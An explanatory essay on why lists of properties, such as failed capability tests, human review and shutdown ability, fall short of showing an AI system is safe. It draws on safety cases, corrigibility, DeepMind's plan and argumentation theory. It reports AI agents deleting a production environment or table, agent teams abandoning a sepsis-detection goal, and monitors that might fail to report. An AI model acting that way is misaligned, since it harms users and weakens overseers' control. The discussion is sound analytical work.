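# Necessary and sufficient conditions in arguments that an AI system is safe

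## What it means for a condition to be necessary or sufficient for safety

A condition is necessary for safety if a system cannot be safe without it, and sufficient if it guarantees that the system is safe. The distinction matters because people usually argue that an AI system is safe by listing its properties, such as that it lacks some dangerous skill, behaved well in tests, or is supervised by a person. Even if safety requires every property on the list, a system with all of them may still cause harm because of something the list omits. Philosophers, safety engineers and outside reviewers of AI companies have all worked on how to find what is missing.

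### The two kinds of condition

*The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (Swartz, 1997) defines A as necessary for B if the falsity of A guarantees the falsity of B, and as sufficient for B if the truth of A guarantees the truth of B. Air is necessary for human life but not sufficient, because a person with plenty of air can still die of thirst, poison or cold. An uneventful flight from Calgary to Vancouver is sufficient for getting to Vancouver but not necessary, because a traveler can also take a train.

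Several conditions are jointly sufficient if together they guarantee the result. For example, a square is a closed, flat figure with four straight sides of equal length and four equal angles. Each of these properties is necessary, and any figure with all of them is a square.

Geometry is an unusually easy case, and Swartz warns against generalising from it. He cites a textbook by Thomas White that lists five conditions for hearing music from a Walkman, a portable cassette player: a working player, good batteries, earphones plugged in, a sound tape with music on it, and correct use of the controls. White called these sufficient "taken all together", but Swartz's students easily added more: the listener must not be deaf, the surroundings must not drown out the earphones, somebody must be wearing them, the tape must not be at the end of its reel, and the listener must not die between pressing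 the button and the first note. Swartz could see no practical limit to the additions.

Nearly all of White's items were fine, but his last step was a mistake that logicians call affirming the consequent. An example is arguing that if the music plays, the batteries are good, so if the batteries are good, the music will play. Adding four more necessary conditions fixes this kind of inference only if the conditions on the list are then sufficient together, and we can't tell whether they are by looking at the list.

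### Safe from what, where and for how long

In aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries, developers often have to set out their reasoning in a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry asks that the argument be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed the same instrument for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In their scheme a developer states an objective, such as keeping a risk below some threshold, and breaks it down into subclaims that "if true, collectively imply that the objective has been met". Joint sufficiency is therefore part of the definition. (Engineers also have notations for drawing such arguments as diagrams.)

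The qualifiers in the definition matter because a claim that something is safe must specify the harm, the setting and the period. The safety engineer Tim Kelly said that "context-free safety is impossible to argue" and invited readers to try arguing that an ordinary house brick is safe. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003), he wanted every safety case to state the system's expected lifetime and anything the argument excludes, such as sabotage.

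Buhl and colleagues specify the harm, the setting and the period in a sketch of a safety case for an imaginary model. The harm is an event that kills at least 1,000 people, and the risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability reaches one in ten million. In the setting, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The period lasts until the model improves by more than an agreed margin, which allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software. After that, the developer has to write a new case.

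If a safety claim doesn't specify which harm and which version of the system it covers, a list of properties can look sufficient for safety when it is sufficient only to prevent some other harm, or only for an earlier version of the system.

### A coding agent that meets five conditions

Suppose an online retailer uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software largely by itself, to maintain its shop. The company's argument for the agent's safety has five parts:

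1. The agent fails tests of dangerous capability. (Failing is the good outcome here: it could not help build a weapon or mount a serious cyberattack.)
2. It behaves well in alignment tests, which check whether a system pursues the aims its developers intend.
3. It runs without internet access.
4. A person reviews its actions.
5. The company can switch it off.

The agent takes up a routine request to tidy a database. A page on the company's internal wiki describes one table as unused, but the page is out of date, and the checkout still uses that table to calculate delivery charges. The agent writes a short, neat change that deletes the table, and cites the page. The reviewer checks that the change agrees with the page and approves it, and nobody can buy anything for six hours.

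All five conditions held throughout.

| Condition | Why it did not prevent the outage |
|---|---|
| 1. Fails tests of dangerous capability | Deleting a table takes no dangerous skill |
| 2. Behaves well in alignment tests | The agent did its assigned job and hid nothing |
| 3. No internet access | The company's own release process carried the change to the live site |
| 4. A person reviews its actions | The reviewer relied on the same outdated page as the agent |
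| 5. The company can switch it off | Switching off the agent does not bring the table back |

The retailer is invented, but the parts of the story are plausible. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts Financial Times reporting that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week in March 2026, one of them lasting six hours. Amazon disputed much of the coverage. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

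An earlier case, from December 2025, comes closer to an agent acting on its own. The Decoder relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Amazon engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes, that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, called the disruption extremely limited, and afterwards required peer review for access to live systems.

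Neither incident matches the example exactly, because a human made the change in March and the review requirement came only after the December incident. Condition 4, done properly, might therefore have been enough, but the figures on human review are not encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of its coding agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, as the company points out, so the rate alone proves little. A test that the software vendor Hyrax describes second-hand is stronger evidence. Human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for this loss of attention. People do better when they review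 larger units of work. By Hyrax's account, users reject 39% of the agent's plans. The phrase "a person reviews its actions" can therefore describe very different amounts of protection.

It is harder to say how often such outages happen. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and British companies, 81% of whom reported a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months. The survey came from Undo, which sells debugging software, and "linked to" is a loose standard. This kind of failure also doesn't require AI. *When nobody checks the work* (Roda) describes two failures in November 2026: a worldwide outage of Microsoft's office services and a halt to all departing flights in the United States. Each followed a routine change whose effects the existing safeguards did not catch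 or contain, and nobody has linked either to AI.

Amazon's quarrel with the press was largely about which factor to call the cause. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed that a cause is at least an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. The stale wiki page could not have produced the outage alone. The outage also required a request that touched the table, an agent and a reviewer who both trusted the page, and a release process that let one change stop every sale. Together these factors were sufficient. If any one had been missing, this particular outage would not have happened, though a different combination could still cause another.

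A safeguard also works by removing a necessary part of some combination that leads to harm. Each such combination, together with its order of events, is a harm pathway. A list of safeguards is sufficient only if it removes at least one necessary part from every harm pathway.

### The completeness premise

What would the retailer have to add to make its argument valid? It needs a statement like this: no sequence of events can lead to a costly outage while all five conditions hold. More generally, an argument from a list needs the premise that nothing outside the list can cause the harm in question. This is the completeness premise. (Theorists of argument would class it as a warrant, a general statement that licenses the step from evidence to claim, and the outage as a defeater, a reason to doubt that step.)

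People often assume that a condition is sufficient for safety without saying so. Kelly writes that when a typical safety report lists the measures taken to reduce risk, the argument, "even if only implicitly", is that those measures are sufficient. Buhl and colleagues find the same in AI companies' safety policies, which assume that a system below certain capability thresholds poses no unacceptable risk. They want safety cases to state and defend that assumption.

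Any statement of the form "if p, then q" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not q, then not p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) illustrates the link between the two kinds of condition with a locked door. If I opened the door without force, I used the key. Using the key was therefore necessary for opening it without force, and my having opened it that way is sufficient to infer that I used the key. The philosopher G. H. von Wright defined sufficiency in terms of necessity: A is sufficient for B when the absence of A is necessary for the absence of B.

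Let A be "the system lacks K", where K is some capability, and let B be "no harm occurs". A is false if the system has K, and B is false if harm occurs. So "lacking K is sufficient for safety" means the same as "K is necessary for harm".

The two sentences do not feel alike. "The agent is safe because it cannot hack" sounds like a modest report about one agent. "Nothing this agent does can cause harm unless it can hack" is a claim about every way in which harm could come about, and the deleted table refutes it. For a list of conditions the form is the same. Write S₁ to S₅ for the retailer's five conditions and H for a costly outage within the stated setting and period:

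(S₁ and S₂ and S₃ and S₄ and S₅) → not H

is equivalent to

H → (not S₁, or not S₂, or not S₃, or not S₄, or not S₅).

In words, whenever there is an outage, at least one of the five conditions has failed. This restates the completeness premise, so it adds no evidence that the agent is safe, but it shows that evidence for the premise must address whether an outage could happen while all five conditions hold. Better test scores on conditions 1 and 2 support the claim that those conditions hold, but have no bearing on that question.

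A claim that a set of conditions is sufficient for safety covers every pathway to harm, so one overlooked pathway refutes it. Buhl and colleagues concede that for general-purpose systems in open-ended use, it is virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually. A defender of the retailer's list could reply that its five conditions were meant to address catastrophes, such as an agent helping with a cyberattack or escaping its operators' control, rather than outages. The conditions do much better against those catastrophes. The reply is reasonable as long as the argument concludes only that the system is safe from them, rather than safe in general.

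Aiming only for "safe enough", as safety cases do, doesn't help much either. With a threshold, the completeness premise becomes the claim that all the unlisted pathways together add too little risk to matter. Under the limit of one in ten million per year, a single unlisted pathway with a yearly probability of one in a million puts the system at ten times the limit, even if every listed pathway has a probability of zero.

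Some philosophers doubt that necessary and sufficient conditions always mirror each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from the linguist James McCawley: "If you touch me, I'll scream." By the contrapositive rule, my screaming is a necessary condition of your touching me, which seems to get the dependence backwards. The usual explanation is that "if" can express a reason why something happens or only a reason for thinking that it happens. Gomes (2009), in *Are Necessary and Sufficient Conditions Converse Relations?*, concludes that the mirroring holds in all cases once both terms are adequately interpreted. Safety arguments are compatible with either view because they need only the inference from harm to K. That inference requires that harm cannot occur without K, whether K causes the harm or merely accompanies it.

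On the simplest textbook reading, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. Suppose the retailer's agent has worked for a month without an outage. Then "if the five conditions hold, there is no outage" is true of that month simply because there was no outage, whether or not the conditions held. But a guarantee has to cover everything that could happen within the setting and period, including requests nobody has made yet.

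### Treating a helpful property as necessary

The opposite error is to call a property necessary when it merely helps. Swartz points out that White makes this error too, by treating good batteries as necessary for a Walkman. A Walkman needs a power source, but it can also run from a mains adapter.

By von Wright's definitions, "X is necessary for safety" means that lacking X is sufficient for a system to be unsafe. Several items on the retailer's list are not necessary in this sense. For example, an agent that can only read code and suggest changes might be safe enough with an internet connection. Buhl and colleagues allow developers to choose among quite different arguments for the same objective: that the system is unable to cause serious harm, that control measures would stop it, that it reliably does not cause harm, or that other AI systems have verified that it will not. If each argument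 can succeed alone, none is necessary. A critic who shows that a developer lacks one familiar safeguard therefore has reason to ask what replaces it, but has not yet shown that the system is unsafe.

Swartz repaired his condition by replacing the batteries with the function they serve. The retailer could likewise replace "a person reviews its actions" with "something stops or reverses a harmful change before customers notice". This version is much more plausibly necessary, and meeting it would also have prevented the outage. But it is harder to test, because checking that something would stop every harmful change requires knowing which changes would be harmful, whereas anyone can check whether a reviewer signed off on a change. The most extreme version, "nothing the agent does causes a costly outage", is both necessary and sufficient, but it only restates what the company set out to show.

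## How alignment plans use lists of requirements

Researchers who publish lists of requirements for safe AI tend to call the items desirable or necessary, or use them to sort research. They rarely say that a system meeting every requirement would be safe. Readers usually draw that conclusion later, when they treat the list as a reason for confidence.

### What researchers claim for each list

A corrigible AI system cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues defined such a system as one that accepts many kinds of outside correction, and they listed some minimum requirements: it must tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and should repair broken safety measures or report them. They then studied a simpler problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and set out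 five desiderata for the formula the agent uses to score outcomes. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build the same behavior into any new systems it creates, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The words "at least" present the items as necessary but allow for others. The paper's abstract calls the desiderata "intuitive" and says that no proposal had yet met them all. *Human Control* (2023) instead argues for a sufficient condition. It formally defines a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability and proves that an agent with this property shuts down when appropriate, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming the user. These three outcomes fall short of safety in general.

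Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared the proposals on four criteria. A proposal has outer alignment if a system that did perfectly on its training objective would do what people want, and inner alignment if the system that training produces will do so. It has training competitiveness if it is an efficient way to build a powerful system, and performance competitiveness if the resulting system performs well against rivals. Criteria for comparing proposals needn't be necessary or sufficient for anything. The two kinds of competitiveness are not safety properties, because a slow and expensive method could produce a safe system, though a company in a hurry might not use it. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field, report that some critics think dividing alignment into outer and inner parts means "carving out problems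 that are not necessary conditions for success".

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, define an AI system as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. This definition makes the three conditions necessary and sufficient for being "aligned", but doesn't establish that they are necessary or sufficient for being safe. They treat the definition as approximate, writing that the three words "seem to capture the majority of what we want", and chose the words partly because they are easy to remember. They considered adding a fourth, "handleable", for systems that follow instructions and respond to feedback, much as a corrigible system would. In an appendix, they warn that they did not choose the criteria with security in mind and that security may need additional work. By security they mean features of the system or its surroundings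 that limit the damage when alignment is incomplete.

Ji and colleagues write that an aligned system should be robust (reliable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), interpretable (people can understand how it reaches decisions), controllable (people can direct it and intervene) and ethical (it respects society's norms and values). They call these "intermediate objectives in service of alignment" and also describe controllability as necessary. Interpretability differs from the other three because a system could be safe even if nobody understood it. At most, interpretability is necessary for knowing that the system is safe. Ji and colleagues want it for roughly this reason, since a dishonest system might pass tests that measure only behavior.

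In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. He considers it unnecessary because people already hold corporations and large computer programs to specifications, regulations and contracts without fully understanding them. He considers it insufficient because he suspects that the inner workings of AI systems are messy, so any description simple enough for people to follow would fail too often to be relied on for control. The comparison with corporations is weaker than it looks, since auditors and courts can examine a company's records and question its staff. Barak concedes that interpretability may still prove necessary.

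Google DeepMind's plan of April 2025 is more explicit about its limits. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how the company would prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They name four areas of risk:

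- misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm
- misalignment, in which the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent
- mistakes, in which the system causes harm without realizing it
- structural risks, which arise among many people, organizations or AI systems, with no single one at fault

Shah and colleagues say that these areas are not exhaustive, and their plan covers only misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes, such as the retailer's outage, because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. Against misuse, DeepMind tests for dangerous capabilities and adds safeguards if it finds any. Against misalignment, it tries to train the system to pursue the intended goals, then monitors and restricts the system in case the training failed. Shah and colleagues think the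 training methods "could be a sufficient solution in principle" but expect holes in practice.

One defense of these lists is that they are only meant to guide research. Shah and colleagues call their approach a "research agenda" and "a roadmap rather than a solution". This is a good answer to the objection that a list is incomplete, but it no longer works once a developer relies on the list to decide how to release a system. DeepMind already does so for misuse, because its Frontier Safety Framework puts the misuse half of the plan into practice. Shah and colleagues accept that such decisions need more than a list. They want a detailed argument that the safeguards "would be sufficient for reducing risk to adequate levels", and a separate team that tries to break the argument's assumptions.

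### From "aligned" to "safe"

People often use "aligned" and "safe" almost interchangeably. Ji and colleagues write that solving the risks from misalignment "requires" alignment, "thereby averting unintended and unfavorable outcomes". "Requires" makes alignment a necessary condition, but "thereby" implies that it is also sufficient. In a footnote, they correct this impression by naming misuse and negligence as further sources of risk.

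The retailer's outage was unintended and unfavorable, but the agent was trying to do what the company wanted. Askell and colleagues note in a footnote that even a maximally aligned agent can act against someone's wishes because it has a mistaken belief about the world. Misuse is a harder problem, because better alignment may make it worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

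"Aligned" also has several meanings. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish task reliability (the system does what people want it to do), social judiciousness (its use does not create or worsen harmful trends in society) and takeover avoidance (it does not pursue harmful goals of its own, such as escaping human control). The retailer's agent was misaligned by the standard of task reliability, because a more competent agent would have checked whether anything still used the table, but it was fine by the standard of takeover avoidance. A company could therefore test for one kind of alignment and draw conclusions about another. The standards can also conflict. Reducing a model's false statements makes it more reliable, but Jha and colleagues note that people worried about takeover may object to making a possibly misaligned system more competent.

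In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) finds the same assumption among critics of AI companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches risks from advanced AI, wants development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Strictly, this only makes a solution necessary for resuming development. Großmann reads it, as most people would, to mean that development could safely resume once the problem is solved. Großmann argues that this would not be safe, because aligned systems might still do serious harm through their effects on institutions and on each other.

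A defender of alignment can reply that alignment is meant only to prevent catastrophes. Großmann answers that this assumes we can identify the catastrophic risks in advance. That is a good objection to anyone who claims to have a complete list of those risks, but it doesn't identify a catastrophe that alignment would fail to prevent. Misuse is a better counterexample, since a system could cause a catastrophe by doing exactly what its user intends.

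### From safe parts to a safe whole

Developers train models to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, and these behaviors "are evaluated at the level of a single agent" (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning AI Teams*). But companies increasingly run agents in teams. If they rely on the single-agent results, they are assuming that well-behaved agents make a well-behaved team, which is an instance of the fallacy of composition.

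Srinivasan and colleagues tested the assumption on five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. To meet the first goal, a program had to catch at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, so the results show which one the agents gave up.

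In each run, either a single agent did the whole job or a project manager divided it among eight coders who could not message each other. Each setup ran about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A small gap on one task therefore did not guarantee a small gap on another.

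The likely cause is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The researchers had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished sepsis program, noticed the missed patients and tried to fix the problem. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but much less on the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

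*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a group of people with a team in which each person had their own agent. The comparison covered 77 scenarios and up to five models from three companies.

| Setting and model | Single agent | Team that can exchange messages |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget, Claude Opus 5 (share of the best possible result) | 64% | 30% |
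| Queue of software changes before a deadline, Claude Opus 5 (share of the best possible result) | 92% | 81% |
| Fully booked clinic, facts spread over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol (urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked) | 93% | 57% |

In the budget scenarios, many agents did nothing as teams grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. When agents placed group orders and bookings, one user's special request was nearly always sent to the agent that made the final purchase, but that agent had the message available by the time it paid in only 47% to 67% of cases.

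A remedy that worked in one setting could fail in another. Adding a lead agent helped with the shared budget but made little difference for group orders. There, letting only a lead check out fixed 47.4% of failed Opus 5 runs, while 45.5% succeeded on a plain rerun. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1%. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised Opus 5 teams to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

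Teams can evidently do better than single agents, so the inference from the agents to the team is sometimes correct, but it needs evidence about the particular team. Both studies used simulated tasks in which the agents could not satisfy every goal, so a low score may reflect a poor compromise rather than bad aims. Großmann concedes that similar experiments do not establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so one could still argue that perfectly aligned agents would make a safe team. But developers have imperfect agents that did well in tests, and the two studies show how such agents can fail together.

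### From a proof about a model to the world

Some researchers prefer mathematical guarantees to a list of test results. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI". Großmann describes it as combining three parts meant to provide "quantitative safety guarantees". A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification.

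Such a proof establishes sufficiency within the world model. To conclude that the real system is safe, we also need the world model to be accurate wherever it matters and the specification to cover the harms we care about. If the retailer had built its world model from the company wiki, a verifier could validly prove from that model that deleting the table is harmless, but deleting it would still break the checkout.

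Großmann considers an accurate world model a strong assumption in open and changing environments, where the model might go out of date. For example, an AI system might help a drug company optimize how a protein binds, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. If a new pathogen later appears that relies on a closely related interaction, the same work becomes useful for causing harm. Großmann also cites results showing that verifying even simple properties of some common neural networks is computationally hard in the worst case, but grants that narrow problems may still be solvable. Shah and colleagues caution that approaches with strong theoretical guarantees may not be ready in time.

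A supporter can answer that every safety argument depends on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where others can check them. This makes a false assumption easier to find than in a list whose completeness is assumed but never stated, but someone still has to compare the model with the world.

### Eight conditions for one plan

The essay *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026) praises DeepMind's plan as the best from any leading AI company, then lists eight conditions on which the plan depends. It presents each condition as necessary: "If any one of those conditions fails, then the whole plan fails." Comparing the conditions with the plan itself suggests that several are not necessary, at least as worded.

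| Condition | Is it necessary for DeepMind's plan? |
|---|---|
| 1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps | Partly. Shah and colleagues rely on there being no large jumps, but not on any limit to the speed of progress |
| 2. Once stronger capabilities emerge, there is enough time to work out safeguards | Not as worded. DeepMind could prepare safeguards beforehand, using forecasts |
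| 3. Somebody can accurately determine which level of capability is dangerous | No. A threshold set too low would also work, at the cost of some unneeded safeguards |
| 4. Tests reveal dangerous capabilities if they exist | Largely, for misuse, because DeepMind adds safeguards when tests find such capabilities |
| 5. The AI used to solve alignment is aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it does not need to be aligned | Only if AI does the alignment research, though AI systems that oversee other AI raise a similar problem |
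| 6. Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment research | Only if AI does the alignment research, and even then another organization might supply it |
| 7. An AI useful enough to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat | Only if AI does the alignment research |
| 8. AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment | Only if AI does the alignment research |

Conditions 5 to 8 all assume that DeepMind will use AI to solve alignment. Shah and colleagues see automation as a way to speed up alignment research, but it isn't their primary aim. They add that their approach could be adapted to make it the primary aim, and that very fast progress might require AI to do more of the safety work. In that case, these four conditions would matter much more.

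A plan can also fail without anyone coming to harm. If DeepMind's tests missed a dangerous capability, its strategy against misuse would have failed, but someone would still have to find and misuse the capability before anyone was harmed. A condition can therefore be necessary for the plan to succeed without being necessary for safety.

The eight conditions are not jointly sufficient either. The essay's author says that the plan depends on many more, and Shah and colleagues themselves add that other leading developers must also adopt the necessary safeguards, because a malicious user can switch to a less secure system.

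### Plans with alternatives

The essay calls DeepMind's plan largely "depth-first", meaning that each step relies on the one before, and recommends that developers write "breadth-first" plans that include alternatives. Suppose action X depends on condition A, action Y works even if A is false but depends on condition B, and action Z works even if A and B are both false but depends on condition C. A developer who takes all three actions can succeed even if two of the conditions fail. If a plan instead needs every condition to hold, its chance of success is much lower than the chance that any single condition holds.

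DeepMind's plan already has some breadth, since monitoring is supposed to limit the harm if training fails. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* also recommends alternatives within each part and asks companies to publish what they would do if a step in their main plan failed. Its author expects this to make it easier to find the biggest holes and see which routes depend on the fewest conditions.

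The advice is sensible, but the argument for it confuses necessary conditions with sufficient ones. If X depends on A, then A is necessary for X. But for the developer to succeed when the other two conditions fail, A would have to be sufficient for X, and likewise B for Y and C for Z. If C is only necessary for Z, then Z could fail for an unlisted reason even when C holds. Each alternative therefore needs its own premise that nothing else is required.

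Alternatives also add less protection when they share a condition. The retailer's agent and human reviewer both relied on the same outdated page and were misled. DeepMind's two lines of defense could similarly fail together if AI systems do the monitoring, so Shah and colleagues say that an argument based on supervision must hold even if the monitors are misaligned and do not report what they see.

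## What philosophy of argument says about unstated premises

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. Most arguments outside mathematics are enthymemes, usually because spelling everything out would bore the listener. Leaving a premise out does no harm unless that premise is doubtful, as "nothing else is required" often is. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to make such premises explicit.

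### A premise that makes any argument valid

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin discussed the argument "Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British subject." It isn't valid, since Harry could have been born there and not be a British subject. It becomes valid if we add the premise "If Harry was born in Bermuda, then Harry is a British subject."

Adding the premise "If the stated premises are true, the conclusion is true" makes any argument valid. For example, "Today is Tuesday, so this bridge will hold" becomes valid once we add "If today is Tuesday, this bridge will hold." But anyone who doubted the original step will doubt the new premise for the same reasons.

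The added premise is still useful in one respect, because it is the weakest premise that makes the argument valid. Call the stated premises P and the conclusion C. The added premise is then "if P, then C". Any other premise R that makes the argument valid must entail C when combined with P, so R alone entails "if P, then C". If that conditional is false, R is false too, and no true premise can make the argument valid. The completeness premise in the retailer's argument is a conditional of this kind. Stating it shows what has to be true, but not how to find out whether it is.

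Treating every step as a missing premise also leads to a regress. In Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but insists on adding the step to the conclusion as a further premise. It then makes the same demand of the new argument, and so on forever. Toulmin avoided this by treating the general statement behind an argument as a license to draw the conclusion.

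### Toulmin's layout

*Layout of Argument (Toulmin)*, a CNRS encyclopedia entry, presents Toulmin's scheme as a conversation in which a challenger keeps asking what supports the last answer. The scheme has six parts. *The Toulmin pattern*, from the UK's defense research laboratory, Dstl, defines them roughly as follows.

| Part | Role | In the argument about Harry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the arguer wants to establish | Harry is a British subject |
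| Data | The facts the arguer starts from | Harry was born in Bermuda |
| Warrant | The general statement that licenses the step | A man born in Bermuda will be a British subject |
| Backing | What gives the warrant its authority | The laws on nationality in British colonies |
| Qualifier | How strongly the data support the claim | "Presumably" |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances in which the warrant does not apply | Both his parents were aliens, or he has become a naturalized American, or … |

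The layout separates two doubts that the all-purpose conditional does not distinguish. Someone can doubt the warrant and ask to see the law, or accept the warrant and still ask whether Harry is an exception.

The dots at the end of the last row are Toulmin's. He gave two exceptions and left the list open, so his layout has a place for exceptions but no test of whether the list is complete. The word "presumably" allows for other exceptions but doesn't help anyone find them.

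### Pollock's two kinds of defeater

Dstl defines a rebuttal as circumstances that set the warrant aside, but adds that a rebuttal contradicts the claim. However, circumstances can set the warrant aside without contradicting the claim. For example, if both of Harry's parents were aliens, his birthplace would no longer show that he is British, but he might have become British in some other way.

The philosopher John Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* makes this distinction precise by separating conclusive reasons, which logically entail their conclusions, from prima facie reasons, which only create a presumption. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this particular case. For example, if a vase looks red and you then notice a red lamp shining on it, the vase's appearance is no longer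 a good reason to call it red. The vase may still be red, because red things also look red in red light.

Someone who looks only for evidence against a conclusion will therefore miss undercutting defeaters. You could look for signs that the vase is not red without ever checking the lamp.

Defeaters can themselves be defeated. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes a way of calculating the result, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. He represented a dispute as a set of arguments together with a record of which ones attack which. A group of arguments is admissible if none of its members attack each other and the group attacks everything that attacks a member. Consider three arguments about the vase:

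- A: The vase looks red, so it is red.
- B: A red lamp is shining on the vase, so its appearance is no guide to its color.
- C: The lamp is unplugged, so it is not shining on anything.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. If all three arguments have been stated, A and C are accepted. Without C, only B is accepted. If nobody has mentioned the lamp, A is accepted because nothing attacks it. A is therefore accepted both when an objection to it has been answered and when nobody has looked for one.

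Pollock's own theory has a similar limit. It judges a conclusion by the evidence a person has, so a visitor who hasn't noticed the lamp is justified in calling the vase red. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn objected that Pollock could test his rules only against intuitions about what a reasonable person would conclude.

### Walton's critical questions

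The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton tried to supply the exceptions in advance. He collected common forms of everyday argument, which he called argumentation schemes, and gave each one a set of critical questions. A list he published in 1996 had 26 schemes. In the scheme for expert opinion, the premises are that E is an expert in a certain field and that E asserts a statement, A, belonging to that field. The conclusion is that A is true. There are six critical questions:

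1. How credible is E as an expert?
2. Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to?
3. What did E say that implies A?
4. Is E personally reliable?
5. Do other experts agree with A?
6. Does E have evidence for A?

Asking any of these questions shifts the burden of proof back to the person who cited the expert and suspends the argument until the question is answered. In Pollock's terms, question 5 is a way to find a rebutting defeater, since another expert's disagreement is a reason to think A false. Questions 1, 4 and 6 are mainly ways to find undercutting defeaters, and questions 2 and 3 are ways to check the premises.

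Schemes also help identify premises a speaker left out. *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* (2002) introduces them alongside enthymemes. If someone says, "The doctor says it's broken, so it's broken," the scheme supplies the missing premise that the doctor is an expert on fractures.

But good answers to all six questions do not guarantee that the conclusion is true. Suppose a structural engineer inspects a bridge in April and calls it sound. She is well qualified and honest, her measurements support her, and no other engineer disagrees. In June a truck hits one of the piers. None of the six questions covers what has happened since April. We could add a seventh question about that, but we would have no more reason to think seven questions are enough.

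In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, Lumer traces this weakness to Walton's method. Other theorists first say what argument is for, such as leading people to justified beliefs, and then work out what a good argument needs. Walton instead collects forms that people already use. Lumer's criticism seems right about completeness, because a collection contains only what the collector has come across. The six questions are still useful as a practical checklist, since few people would think of all of them unprompted.

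### Sufficiency and known objections

Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, who helped found informal logic, the study of everyday argument, proposed a more general test in their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977). The premises of a good argument must be relevant to the conclusion, acceptable to the audience and sufficient to support the conclusion. "Sufficient" here means strong enough to make it reasonable to accept the conclusion, a much weaker requirement than guaranteeing it.

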